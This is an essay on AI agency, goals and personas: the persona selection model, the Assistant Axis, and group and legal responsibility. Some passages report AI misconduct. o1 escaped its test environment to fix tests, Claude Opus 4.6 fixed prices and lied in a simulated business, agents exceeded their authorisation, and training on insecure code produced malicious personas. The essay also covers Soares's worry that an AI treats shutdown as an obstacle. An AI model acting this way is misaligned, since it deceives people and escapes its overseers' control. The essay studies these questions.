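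### Whether "a resource, not an entity" makes sense

*Why intelligence isn't a thing*, another of Drexler's essays, sums up his position by calling intelligence "a resource, not an entity". Some readers complain that they can't tell what this means or why anyone would confuse the two.

The phrase recalls a 1949 example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor wrongly expects the university to be one more building. Drexler suggests that people make a similar mistake when they look at many AI systems that solve problems and then ask what "the AI" will do.

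But the slogan establishes very little by itself. Strength is not an entity either, yet there are strong people, and what they want matters a great deal. Something can also be both a resource and an entity. A company's employees are a resource for its managers, and each is still a person with their own plans. To show that AI will remain a resource, Drexler has to show that nothing in it will have such plans, and his argument about training supports that claim better than the slogan does.

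A clearer version of the claim is that a group of AI systems can solve almost any problem even though neither the group nor any lasting part of it has goals of its own. This claim is coherent and testable. For example, people could replace one system or give it a different job and see whether the others try to prevent this. They could also check whether the systems start projects that nobody requested.

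Drexler concedes that powerful AI agents are possible, but he thinks they would add surprisingly little value because other arrangements could do as much. Developers have built agents anyway. Evans and colleagues mention OpenClaw, a platform for building AI agents that persist on a computer. This makes the pool of services look more like one option among several than a description of where AI is heading, though it doesn't prove that agents are necessary.

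### The case against the agent as a model

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, go further than Drexler and suggest that researchers may be holding AI back by thinking in terms of agents at all. They complain that definitions of an agent differ from field to field, are hard to turn into measurements, and can be broad enough to include soap bubbles. They distinguish three kinds of system:

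- Agential systems produce and maintain themselves and are fully autonomous. At present, only living things qualify.
- Agentic systems, such as tool-using language models, give an impression of agency.
- Non-agentic systems are tools that do not even give the impression.

Some researchers argue that a language model consists of mathematical operations on large arrays of numbers, and that words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing to a precise description of those operations. They would rather study how intelligence arises from whole systems, models of the world, or the physical properties of materials.

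Their warning about vague definitions is fair, as the thermostat shows. Their argument from mathematics is weaker. People have beliefs even though a description of their brain cells would not mention any, and describing a complicated system as having goals can be the shortest way to predict what it will do.

The definition of agential systems rules out too much in advance. A company's AI system could pursue a goal for years, adapt when its circumstances changed and resist attempts to stop it, but it would not meet the definition if engineers had built it and continued to repair its computers. That would be an important difference from an animal, but it would do little to protect anyone in the system's way.

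### A society of people and AI agents

Evans and colleagues argue against the idea of a single enormous mind that improves itself until it has godlike intelligence, which they consider "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption." They have no objection to agents, and expect intelligence to grow the way a city does, as more people and AI agents work together, compete and argue.

Their main evidence is historical. Primates' intelligence increased with the size of their social groups, language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept a grain store's accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent" than the scribe. As with the wheat market,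 this describes what the system achieved. Someone who attributes intelligence to people rather than systems could credit the officials who designed the accounts and those who used them to decide how much grain to store.

Evans and colleagues draw a parallel with AI. One agent may divide a difficult problem among copies of itself, which pass harder parts on to further copies, and the group breaks up when the problem is solved. Some groups will include people, since one person may direct many agents and one agent may serve many people. Evans and colleagues also cite the debates that Kim and colleagues detected inside reasoning models.

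Evans and colleagues argue that whether such a society works depends less on its agents' identities than on their ability to fill roles. A court can function because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever they are. Evans and colleagues want AI agents to have similar institutions that check one another. For instance, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for unfair effects.

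The historical argument has a gap. Human intelligence may have grown through societies because it had no other way to grow quickly. People could not enlarge their brains, run them faster or copy knowledge directly from one to another. Engineers can do all of these things with AI, so the next large increase in intelligence might not need to be social.

Genewein and colleagues treat collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence. The others are scaling up human-level AI with more computing power, discovering a fundamentally different kind of AI, and having AI systems improve AI. The routes can also combine. They define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The date prevents the experts from building a superintelligence to solve the problem for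 them. One model or millions of agents could meet this standard, so the definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would have a single self.

A society can lack a single self, as human societies do. It is harder to show that such a society would stay that way. Evans and colleagues themselves write that a corporation or state acts with a collective agency that no member can fully control. Genewein and colleagues, citing List and Pettit, suggest that AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated companies, with beliefs and motives different from those of their members. They cite Drexler's services as one possible origin of such groups. A group agent like this could become a goal-seeker much like the one Bostrom describes.

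AI collectives could also be more unified than any human institution. People can talk to only a few others at a time, so large companies need layers of managers, and information gets lost between them. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could talk directly with every employee. At the extreme, all the members might be copies of one agent. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether near-identical models would gain much from working together.

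A firm staffed by a million copies of one AI model would come closer to having a personality than any company does today. A human company's employees differ in temperament, but the copies would have the same manner and habits of judgement in every department, and a new copy could replace any that stopped.

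## Whether hard tasks require goals, and whether goals bring a personality

A firm staffed entirely by AI could replace a human company only if it could finish work that takes months and rarely goes to plan. Some writers think such work requires goals, which would rule out a superintelligence made only of Drexler's services. Even if they are right, it does not follow that a system with goals would have a personality. People tend to conflate the two claims because humans have both goals and personalities.

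### Soares on wanting

In 2023 people often observed that AI systems were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with careful foreshadowing, and that they didn't seem to want anything. Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argued that year that these were more or less the same fact.

He used "want" in a behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

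Soares's reason is that the real world is too full of surprises for anyone to plan a long task completely in advance. Suppose a biologist will run 30 experiments, each with two possible results, and the best choice of experiment always depends on the results so far. A complete plan would need one instruction for the first experiment, two for the second, four for the third and so on:

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{29} = 2^{30} - 1 \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}$$

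Like Block's list of conversations, this plan is too long for anyone to write, so something has to work out each step as the results come in. It also has to keep aiming at the same outcome, because a system that changed its target after every setback would rarely reach the original one.

Soares added that the target might not be the one the developers intended, and that a system very good at overcoming obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. He admitted that he had argued even less for the claim about unintended targets.

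He also called his main point almost tautological, which makes it hard to dispute but limits what it shows. If wanting a result means reliably reaching it despite obstacles, then any system that reliably completes hard tasks wants to complete them, by definition. It doesn't follow that the system will want anything once the task is over, or that it will resist a change of instructions.

### Christiano's reply

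Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system may be very good at identifying which action would produce the most of X without wanting X. A company building a bridge, for instance, could describe the latest delays to such a system every morning, ask what to do next, and follow the advice. The bridge would get built despite the unexpected delays. If the company asked how to demolish the bridge, the system would answer just as well.

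Christiano pointed out that if "want" is defined so that this system wants the bridge, then users can change what it wants by typing a different question. Warnings about AI usually concern wants that people cannot control or test for, so he thought the argument switched from a harmless meaning of the word to a dangerous one.

The disagreement depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. The company and its adviser together pursue the bridge. If a simple program asks the questions instead of the company, the program and the model together still pursue the bridge, although the model alone has no lasting goal. Another participant in the discussion suggested that a system can reach long-run goals even if the parts doing the work have none, and said this seems common in companies.

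Goals can also be temporary. One commenter compared many human wants to a business that makes apple pies while they are profitable and closes without resistance when they are not. Someone replied that the owners' deeper goals, such as earning a living, persist. That is true of people, but an AI agent might get its deeper goal from whoever assigns the task.

A chess engine can reach checkmate from a huge number of positions, whatever its opponent tries, so in Soares's sense it wants to win. But this want is narrow. The engine will do nothing if its opponent tips over the board, because it represents only the game. An agent managing a building project has to deal with suppliers, budgets and officials, and it may well represent the possibility that someone will switch it off. The variety of obstacles a system can handle therefore matters at least as much as the length of its tasks.

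### Gwern on tools and agents

People might want more than answers, even if a system that only answers questions could do everything they need. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI should work like Google Maps. Karnofsky says tools and agents both first calculate which action would score best. A tool then shows its user the result, whereas an agent carries out the action. In his account, programmers can separate the calculation from the action, so they can build a system that only does the calculation.

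Gwern's economic objection is that people want to arrive, not just to receive good directions, and that human approval slows everything down. Suppose a person's check takes up a share h of the time needed for each decision, and the machine's part becomes s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

If human checking takes up half the time a task needs, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. This is a severe disadvantage for a firm that trades shares in fractions of a second. Human supervisors may also stop improving the results. In chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

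Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose researchers have 500 patients and want to find the best of five drugs. A fixed trial gives each drug to 100 patients. An adaptive trial might give each drug to 20 patients, drop the three that look worst, and split the remaining 400 between the other two, for a total of 220 patients each. Statistical uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of patients, so the estimates for those two drugs would be about a third less uncertain. This helps researchers find the best drug only if it wasn't among the three they dropped.

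A short general proof also shows that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, as long as the agent has learned when not to act. An agent can always choose not to act, and then it does whatever a tool would do.

These arguments give good reasons to expect people to build agents, but not to expect agents with goals of their own. A system that chooses which patient gets which drug is taking actions, but those choices can be its whole job, with a fixed budget and an end date. Language models also acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting text that people had written, without taking any actions in the world. Gwern answers that GPT-3 (a language model from 2020) learned to imitate agents by learning to predict text about them, so even a pure predictor may contain the makings of an agent.

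### Learning by doing

A philosophical case for linking agency with intelligence comes from a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, which they updated in July 2026. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and its options
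- having goals and directing its resources towards them
- estimating the value of each option
- choosing and starting an action
- planning a sequence of actions and checking its progress
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less independently

A sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place to settle on a reef, has a low profile as an agent, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Chai and Railton are willing to call both of them agents, provided people remember how limited they are.

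They think agency is a source of intelligence because every action is also an experiment. An animal that expects food behind a rock and finds none learns that its model of the world was wrong. They argue that intelligence and agency evolved together for this reason, and they see the same process in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for board games. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input.

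AlphaZero is good evidence that acting helps a system learn, but people gave it the rules and the definition of winning. Chai and Railton write that people still set the goals of most AI agents, which can only choose sub-goals and carry out plans. They add that agency in general doesn't require this, since animals and people revise their final goals too. A system that revised its goals might adapt better to a changing world, but it would also be less useful to whoever assigned the original ones.

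### Boudry on two kinds of goal

Soares, Gwern, and Chai and Railton all apply the same idea of a goal to animals and machines. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this is a mistake. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that evolved creatures have drives that persist in every context and serve a self that tries to stay alive, whereas the targets people give to digital systems are narrow, depend on the context and involve no self.

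Boudry's example is deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else does not know that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes benefit because mimicry that fools predators helps them leave more copies. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains no such benefit, since its future spread does not depend on whether it fools a user. On this view, text that looks deceptive is no more evidence of deception than a chatbot's declaration of undying love is evidence of love.

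Boudry's account explains why a trained system need not share an animal's fear of death, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect only narrow behaviour. Developers do not program targets into a language model line by line, and training can produce traits that nobody aimed for. A system could also keep overcoming obstacles even if evolution gave it no stake in the result. Boudry accepts that an AI's false statements can be worrying even without a selfish motive, and that natural selection among self-copying AI systems could eventually produce real drives.

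Boudry is right that critics and supporters of AI risk sometimes talk past each other about unity. Séb Krier, who works at Google, complained that a scenario by the AI Futures Project assumed that a capable system must be a unitary entity with its own drives. The project replied that it expected many AIs with many different goals. But Boudry reads Krier as asking whether each AI would have goals coherent enough to make it a single agent. The existence of many AIs does not answer that question, just as the existence of many traders does not show that each one is consistent.

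### What AI agents do now

AI systems have become much better at long tasks since Soares wrote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a system succeeds half the time. Its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was about three and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer ones. Most employers would also want a success rate far above one in two, and the estimates don't measure whether a system has goals of its own.

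Some evidence of goal-directed behaviour is more direct. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their AI agents went beyond what anyone had authorised while pursuing goals they had been assigned.

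This behaviour fits Soares's claim that systems that can do long tasks will push past obstacles, including some that people put there on purpose. It also fits Christiano's claim that the target can come from the prompt, because people supplied the target in these cases. Hard tasks seem to require something that keeps working towards a result for as long as the task lasts. So far there is much less evidence that they require goals that outlast the task.

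### The persona selection model

If an AI agent has goals, they might belong to a character with a temperament, as a person's goals do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, defend a version of this idea called the persona selection model, although they are unsure how much it explains. They say many others had the idea before them.

The argument starts with pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text. To continue a story about David, whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. Predicting millions of stories, speeches and online arguments therefore teaches it to simulate many different characters. Post-training then selects one of these characters, a helpful AI called the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, people who talk to an AI assistant are mainly dealing with the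 Assistant, much as a reader deals with a character rather than the author.

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning and not malicious. A well-meaning character slips a security hole into someone's code, unasked, 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. If two separate training examples contain such holes, Bayes' rule changes the odds to

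$$99 \times 0.01^2 : 1 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0099 : 0.25$$

or about 25 to 1 in favour of malice. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters would have written it, and the odds would hardly change.

Real models behave much like this. When researchers trained models to insert security holes into code, the models also began saying in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. This mostly did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Researchers trained another model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it also answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, writing that the United States had 38 states.

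A reader of the post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily, since most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. Marks answered that the experiment's examples looked deliberate, and that the bird names are harder to explain away. Both points are reasonable, but the theory would be more convincing if it predicted surprising results before researchers found them.

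AI assistants also describe themselves in ways that make more sense for a human character than for a machine. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced panicky text while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Its developers had no obvious reason to train it to panic.

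Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that controls much of the malicious behaviour that follows training on insecure code. The same feature becomes active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. The training seems to have strengthened a kind of character the model could already represent. Marks and colleagues warn, however, that features left over from pre-training may be the easiest for researchers to interpret. If so, the research so far overstates the importance of personas.

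### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the Assistant persona inside three language models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant and comedian to ghost and swarm, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the model's internal activity for each role and searched for the main ways these averages differed.

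In all three models, roles varied most along a range from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default Assistant was near the evaluator and consultant end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant.

Moving a model's activity along this axis changes how it describes itself. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was a language model. When the researchers moved its activity away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. When they moved it further, it wrote about praying to the god of the code.

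The researchers also took two models without post-training and pushed them towards the Assistant end. When these models completed sentences such as "My job is to", they wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about religious purposes. Much of the Assistant therefore seems to come from helpful people in the training text, as the persona selection model predicts.

The character is not very stable. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or editing, but drifted away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Models that had drifted were more likely to answer harmful requests, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used the rule

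$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the Assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity points in that direction, and τ is the minimum allowed value. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the measurement is 3, the rule adds 2v to h, which raises the measurement to 5. It leaves a measurement of 7 unchanged. Applying the rule to several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the model's character, without reducing its scores on a set of ability tests.

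A personality has to be stable across situations. Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona, so it has not given the model much of a personality. The models' default characters still differed recognisably. Gemma's was close to traits such as calm and methodical, while Llama's was closer to diplomatic and supportive. But all three models are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, whose characters may be more stable.

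### Goals outside the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of an AI assistant's goals belong to the Assistant. They describe a range of possibilities, one of which is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The table lists three of these possibilities.

| View | What has the goals | Does knowing the Assistant's character explain the system's behaviour? |
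|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The underlying model, which plays the Assistant for alien reasons of its own | No |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Not entirely |
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the model simulates as a computer runs programs | Yes |

On the router view, a system could pursue a goal that none of its characters has, just as a company can pursue profit through employees who care only about their own targets. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users talking. It might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters seeks attention.

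Some evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's unfinished message. The message offered an easy probability problem if a coin came up heads and asked for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails, then broke off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variations, it favoured the outcome that led to the more agreeable task, while the version without post-training typically gave each outcome about 50% of the time.

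The model was completing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text outside its own part. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired those preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the experiment settles the matter. They also point out that post-trained models usually just continue a document when used outside conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden agent that is always pursuing its own plans.

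Chai and Railton reject talk of personality for a different reason. They hold that chatbots have no unified self, consciousness or feelings, and so only shallowly simulate traits such as supportiveness. This would rule out a personality in the full human sense, but not a stable pattern of behaviour, which is what psychologists measure and other people have to deal with.

### Whether more training makes models less human-like

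The persona selection model could become less accurate as developers do more post-training, especially reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Such rewards depend on whether the answer is right, so they don't directly encourage an AI to stay close to any human character.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled about 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments and measured how much probability language models assigned to those responses. Post-trained models nearly always predicted people's responses less well than the models they came from.

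The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But among Qwen's instruction-following models, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, perhaps because post-training replaces common human errors with correct answers.

This is weaker evidence about personality than it first appears. Binz and colleagues tested how well a model predicts thousands of different people, and a model that settled into one consistent character would probably get worse at that, just as a very distinctive person might be bad at guessing what strangers will do. The study also did not separate reinforcement learning from other kinds of post-training. Further training on data from psychology experiments improved one model's predictions of people in new experiments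 by 0.28 standard deviations, so the effect of further training depends on what developers train for.

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026), one of two other studies of how models respond to instructions to play a character, compares several families of models. It reports that the family trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers was the most stable when researchers assigned it different personas. It also describes a trade-off in which a model whose work does not change with its persona may play the persona less faithfully. For example, a model told to be a kindergartner may solve a maths problem correctly without sounding like a small child. The families differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the difference in stability.

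*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) addresses goals more directly, because the models had to choose what to practise. Most of them chose differently from people, and telling them to act like human participants made little difference. A system can therefore sound human while choosing its goals differently from people.

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes models less than one might expect. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites research indicating that rewards for correct answers may mainly activate abilities a model already has. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, similar rewards even made a small model's reasoning more like a conversation. But Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during later training. They also report an impression, which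 they did not measure, that the persona selection model did not become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

Marks and colleagues compare later training to the evolution of limbs. Bats, whales and humans all have versions of the same forelimb bones, because evolution usually modifies existing structures. Training may likewise adapt existing characters as long as they are a convenient way to do the job. Characters might be less convenient for a system that runs hundreds of factories from sensor readings, since no character in a novel has done anything similar.

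### Goals without a character

AlphaZero shows that goals do not have to bring a personality. It started with random settings and learned from its own games, so it had no human characters to draw on. It pursues victory with superhuman skill but has no warmth, shyness or sense of humour. Soares also expected that AI systems would not share the details of human emotions, even if they wanted things in his sense of the word.

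Goals may still bring a few traits. Any agent that succeeds at long tasks will look persistent, and one that gathers information before acting may look curious. But two agents could share those habits and differ in everything else people mean by personality. Today's AI assistants have recognisable manners mainly because they learned from human writing and developers chose and refined a character. If future systems have personalities, it will probably be for the same reasons, not because they are good at difficult work.

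But AlphaZero plays only board games, so it cannot show what a broadly capable agent would be like. The most informative experiment would be to train a system from scratch without human text until it could handle many kinds of task, then check whether it had a stable temperament. Nobody has come close to building such a system. A more practical experiment would be to give copies of one language model different amounts of reinforcement learning, keep everything else the same, and compare their traits across coding, negotiation and emotional conversations. Repeating the coin toss with each copy could reveal preferences that its usual character does not explain.

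Researchers could test whether hard tasks require lasting goals by giving an agent many long assignments with conflicting aims, then changing or cancelling each one halfway through. An agent of the kind Christiano described would drop the old aim and work equally well towards the new one. If an agent kept returning to the same end across assignments, or tried to prevent the change, that would be evidence of a goal nobody had assigned.

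## What depends on calling something intelligent or an agent

Two people can agree about everything a market does and still argue about whether it is intelligent. In 1984 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. People agree on how a submarine moves through water. English speakers don't call it swimming, though they do say that aeroplanes fly, and engineers don't need to decide whether the word applies.

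### Banning the word

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) describes a way to tell whether a dispute is only about words. In one of its examples, from the philosopher William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

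Meanings are not always so easy to separate, so Chalmers proposes a test called the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, argue about that instead. If there is none, the dispute was probably only about the word.

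People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find, if they stop using the word "planet", that they agree about its size and orbit. But if they disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer, they will probably still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim after they stop using the word "murderer". The result also depends on who is arguing, since two people can disagree about a sentence because they use a word in it differently, while another two disagree about the same sentence because they believe different facts.

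Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition its own label in disputes over questions such as "What is intelligence?" Here, intelligence₁ is the ability to solve problems in varied circumstances, and intelligence₂ is the ability to solve them by understanding them. Weyl can say that markets have a great deal of intelligence₁, and Farrell and colleagues need not object. Neither side has to claim that markets have intelligence₂. Much of their disagreement about markets is therefore verbal, but the table shows which disagreements may remain.

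| Disputed claim | What both sides can accept | What they may still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| The market is intelligent | Prices move goods towards those who will pay most, and no trader needs to understand the whole | How well the market would do with less able traders; how it would cope with events no trader had foreseen; when officials should defer to it |
| The market is an agent | It responds to price caps, bans and shortages in organised ways, through the choices of many people | Whether it would reduce harms that affect nobody who trades in it; whether one set of goals fits its behaviour after wealth changes hands; whether anyone can hold it responsible |

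The claim about agency is more open to dispute. Someone who thinks the invisible hand really pursues the public good should expect it to protect a fishery from fertiliser without any new law, but a person who thinks only the traders have goals would not expect this. Observing what happens to the fishery could show who is right.

Dijkstra's comparison works for people who already agree about what a machine can do and whether it feels anything. Others will still disagree after they stop using the word "think", for example about whether a language model will notice a problem that nobody has described before.

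Chalmers allows an exception for very basic concepts, because banning a word can leave people with no way to state a real disagreement. Consciousness is a plausible example. A disagreement about whether rabbits feel pain doesn't seem to be about language, but the two sides could hardly explain it without "feel", "experience" or a similar word. Chalmers also points out that even a verbal question can have serious consequences, as when a court decides what counts as murder.

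### Who decides what counts as an agent

Calling something an agent has consequences of this kind because people tend to blame agents for what they do. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) compares how AI researchers use the word with how sociologists and linguistic anthropologists use it. Linguistic anthropologists study, among other things, how people talk about who did something. Grammar offers clues in some languages, where the word for "boy" takes one marker in "the boy threw the rock" and another in "the boy fell".

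Timaite and Castelle closely read a small selection of influential AI publications and checked which features of agency each definition included. Some features are abilities to control behaviour, design it to achieve something, and anticipate how others will react. Others concern accountability, meaning whether people praise or blame the system, give it rights to act, or expect it to meet obligations. All six of the 1990s definitions they tabulate include control and design. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes anticipation or obligation, and none includes praise and blame.

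They conclude that agency is a status people give one another in social life, not something an individual system has more or less of. They therefore think it makes no sense to call AI "increasingly agentic". To show what AI lacks, they ask whether anyone would accept a gift from an AI agent and feel bound to give one in return. They also warn that companies have an incentive to present their products as agents, because the public may then blame the product when something goes wrong.

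The warning is more convincing than the theory. People have mistakenly attributed agency to storms and volcanoes. Kenton and colleagues proposed testing for agency by changing the effects of a system's actions to see whether it adapts. The results do not depend on whether observers consider the system an agent. Using Chalmers's labels again, let agency₁ be the ability to adapt actions to a goal, and agency₂ the status of someone whom others hold to account. A language model that fixes prices in a simulated business shows some agency₁, whether or not anyone has given it agency₂.

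### Blaming a company

In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized. Almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the harm. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap.

A gap does not prove that the company was to blame, because sometimes nobody is. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre, where the pedestrians, the police and the local government have all behaved reasonably. To tell such cases apart, he sets three conditions for holding anything responsible:

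- It is an agent that can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgements.
- It has the information it needs to make those judgements, or can reasonably get it.
- It has enough freedom and control to choose.

A company can meet these conditions if it has suitable procedures, such as a safety committee that can stop a ship from sailing. A crowd of pedestrians meets none of them. Feelings are not among the conditions, so a company that feels nothing can still be responsible.

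An individualist would prefer to divide all the blame among the members. Suppose nine directors vote seven to two for a dangerous sailing schedule. Each of the seven can point out that the plan would have passed without their vote. One reply is that a vote contributed if some set of votes was enough to pass the plan with it but not without it. Any five of the seven votes were enough and four were not, so all seven directors contributed.

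This solves the problem of the unnecessary vote but does not help when nobody voted for the result. A board that votes separately on each condition can build a factory that every director opposes. In List's example, a court that votes this way finds a defendant liable although none of its three judges thinks he is.

In List's view, managers may still be to blame for what they carried out, directors and shareholders for what they authorised, and founders for how they designed the organisation. He argues only that the company may bear some responsibility beyond the total of theirs. A court can fine the company or restrict what it does. He also suggests that companies in dangerous industries should have to show, before they receive a licence, that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible.

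Punishing a company can hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as employees who lose their jobs after a large fine. The best reason to punish a company anyway is that it can change its procedures in response. In 2007 Britain made it easier to convict organisations of manslaughter for gross failures in how senior managers run them, so prosecutors no longer need to find one guilty senior person.

### "The market decided"

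A market is a poor target for blame because it doesn't meet List's conditions. A wheat price can reflect a drought on another continent, but the price mechanism doesn't consider whether it is fair for a poor town to go without bread. Only the traders can be punished, so a government that wanted to fine "the wheat market" would have to decide which of them should pay.

Saying that "the market decided" can hide decisions that people made. Suppose a chain gives this explanation for closing a town's only pharmacy. The landlord may have raised the rent, the directors may have preferred a 12% return elsewhere to a 6% return in the town, and a government department may have cut the fee for each prescription. Each could have acted differently, and residents could ask why they didn't. The phrase also makes the closure sound like a judgement on what the town needs, when prices respond only to what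 people are able and willing to pay.

Sometimes the phrase is nearly accurate. If thousands of customers separately switched to a cheaper online pharmacy and the shop would have lost money at any rent, there may be no one in particular to blame. But people write the rules of markets and can change them, so legislators who knew that the town would lose its pharmacy may be responsible for leaving the rules as they were.

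### Why companies are legal persons

The law can treat something as a person without settling whether it is intelligent or an agent. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes instrumental reasons for legal personhood, which concern its usefulness, from inherent reasons, which concern what a being deserves. Companies have legal personhood mainly for instrumental reasons. If 500 investors owned a factory directly, a supplier might have to make a contract with all of them and revise it whenever one died or sold their share. A company can own the factory, sign the contract and continue to exist when its investors change. Investors also usually risk only the money they put in.

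Lawyers have never agreed on what a corporation is as a legal person. The US Supreme Court in 1819 called it "an artificial being, invisible, intangible". Under other theories, it is shorthand for agreements among its members, or a real entity with interests of its own. Chesterman quotes the philosopher John Dewey as observing that courts do their work without settling the question. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand also have legal personhood. A river has no beliefs or goals, so legal personhood is not evidence of agency.

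In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for any damage they cause. Chesterman thinks most states could do this but should not do so now. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim compensation from the car, which owns nothing. Software also doesn't need to be a person to make contracts, because existing law can treat its actions as those of its user. He would rather require developers to keep their code traceable, supervise their systems and set money aside for possible harm.

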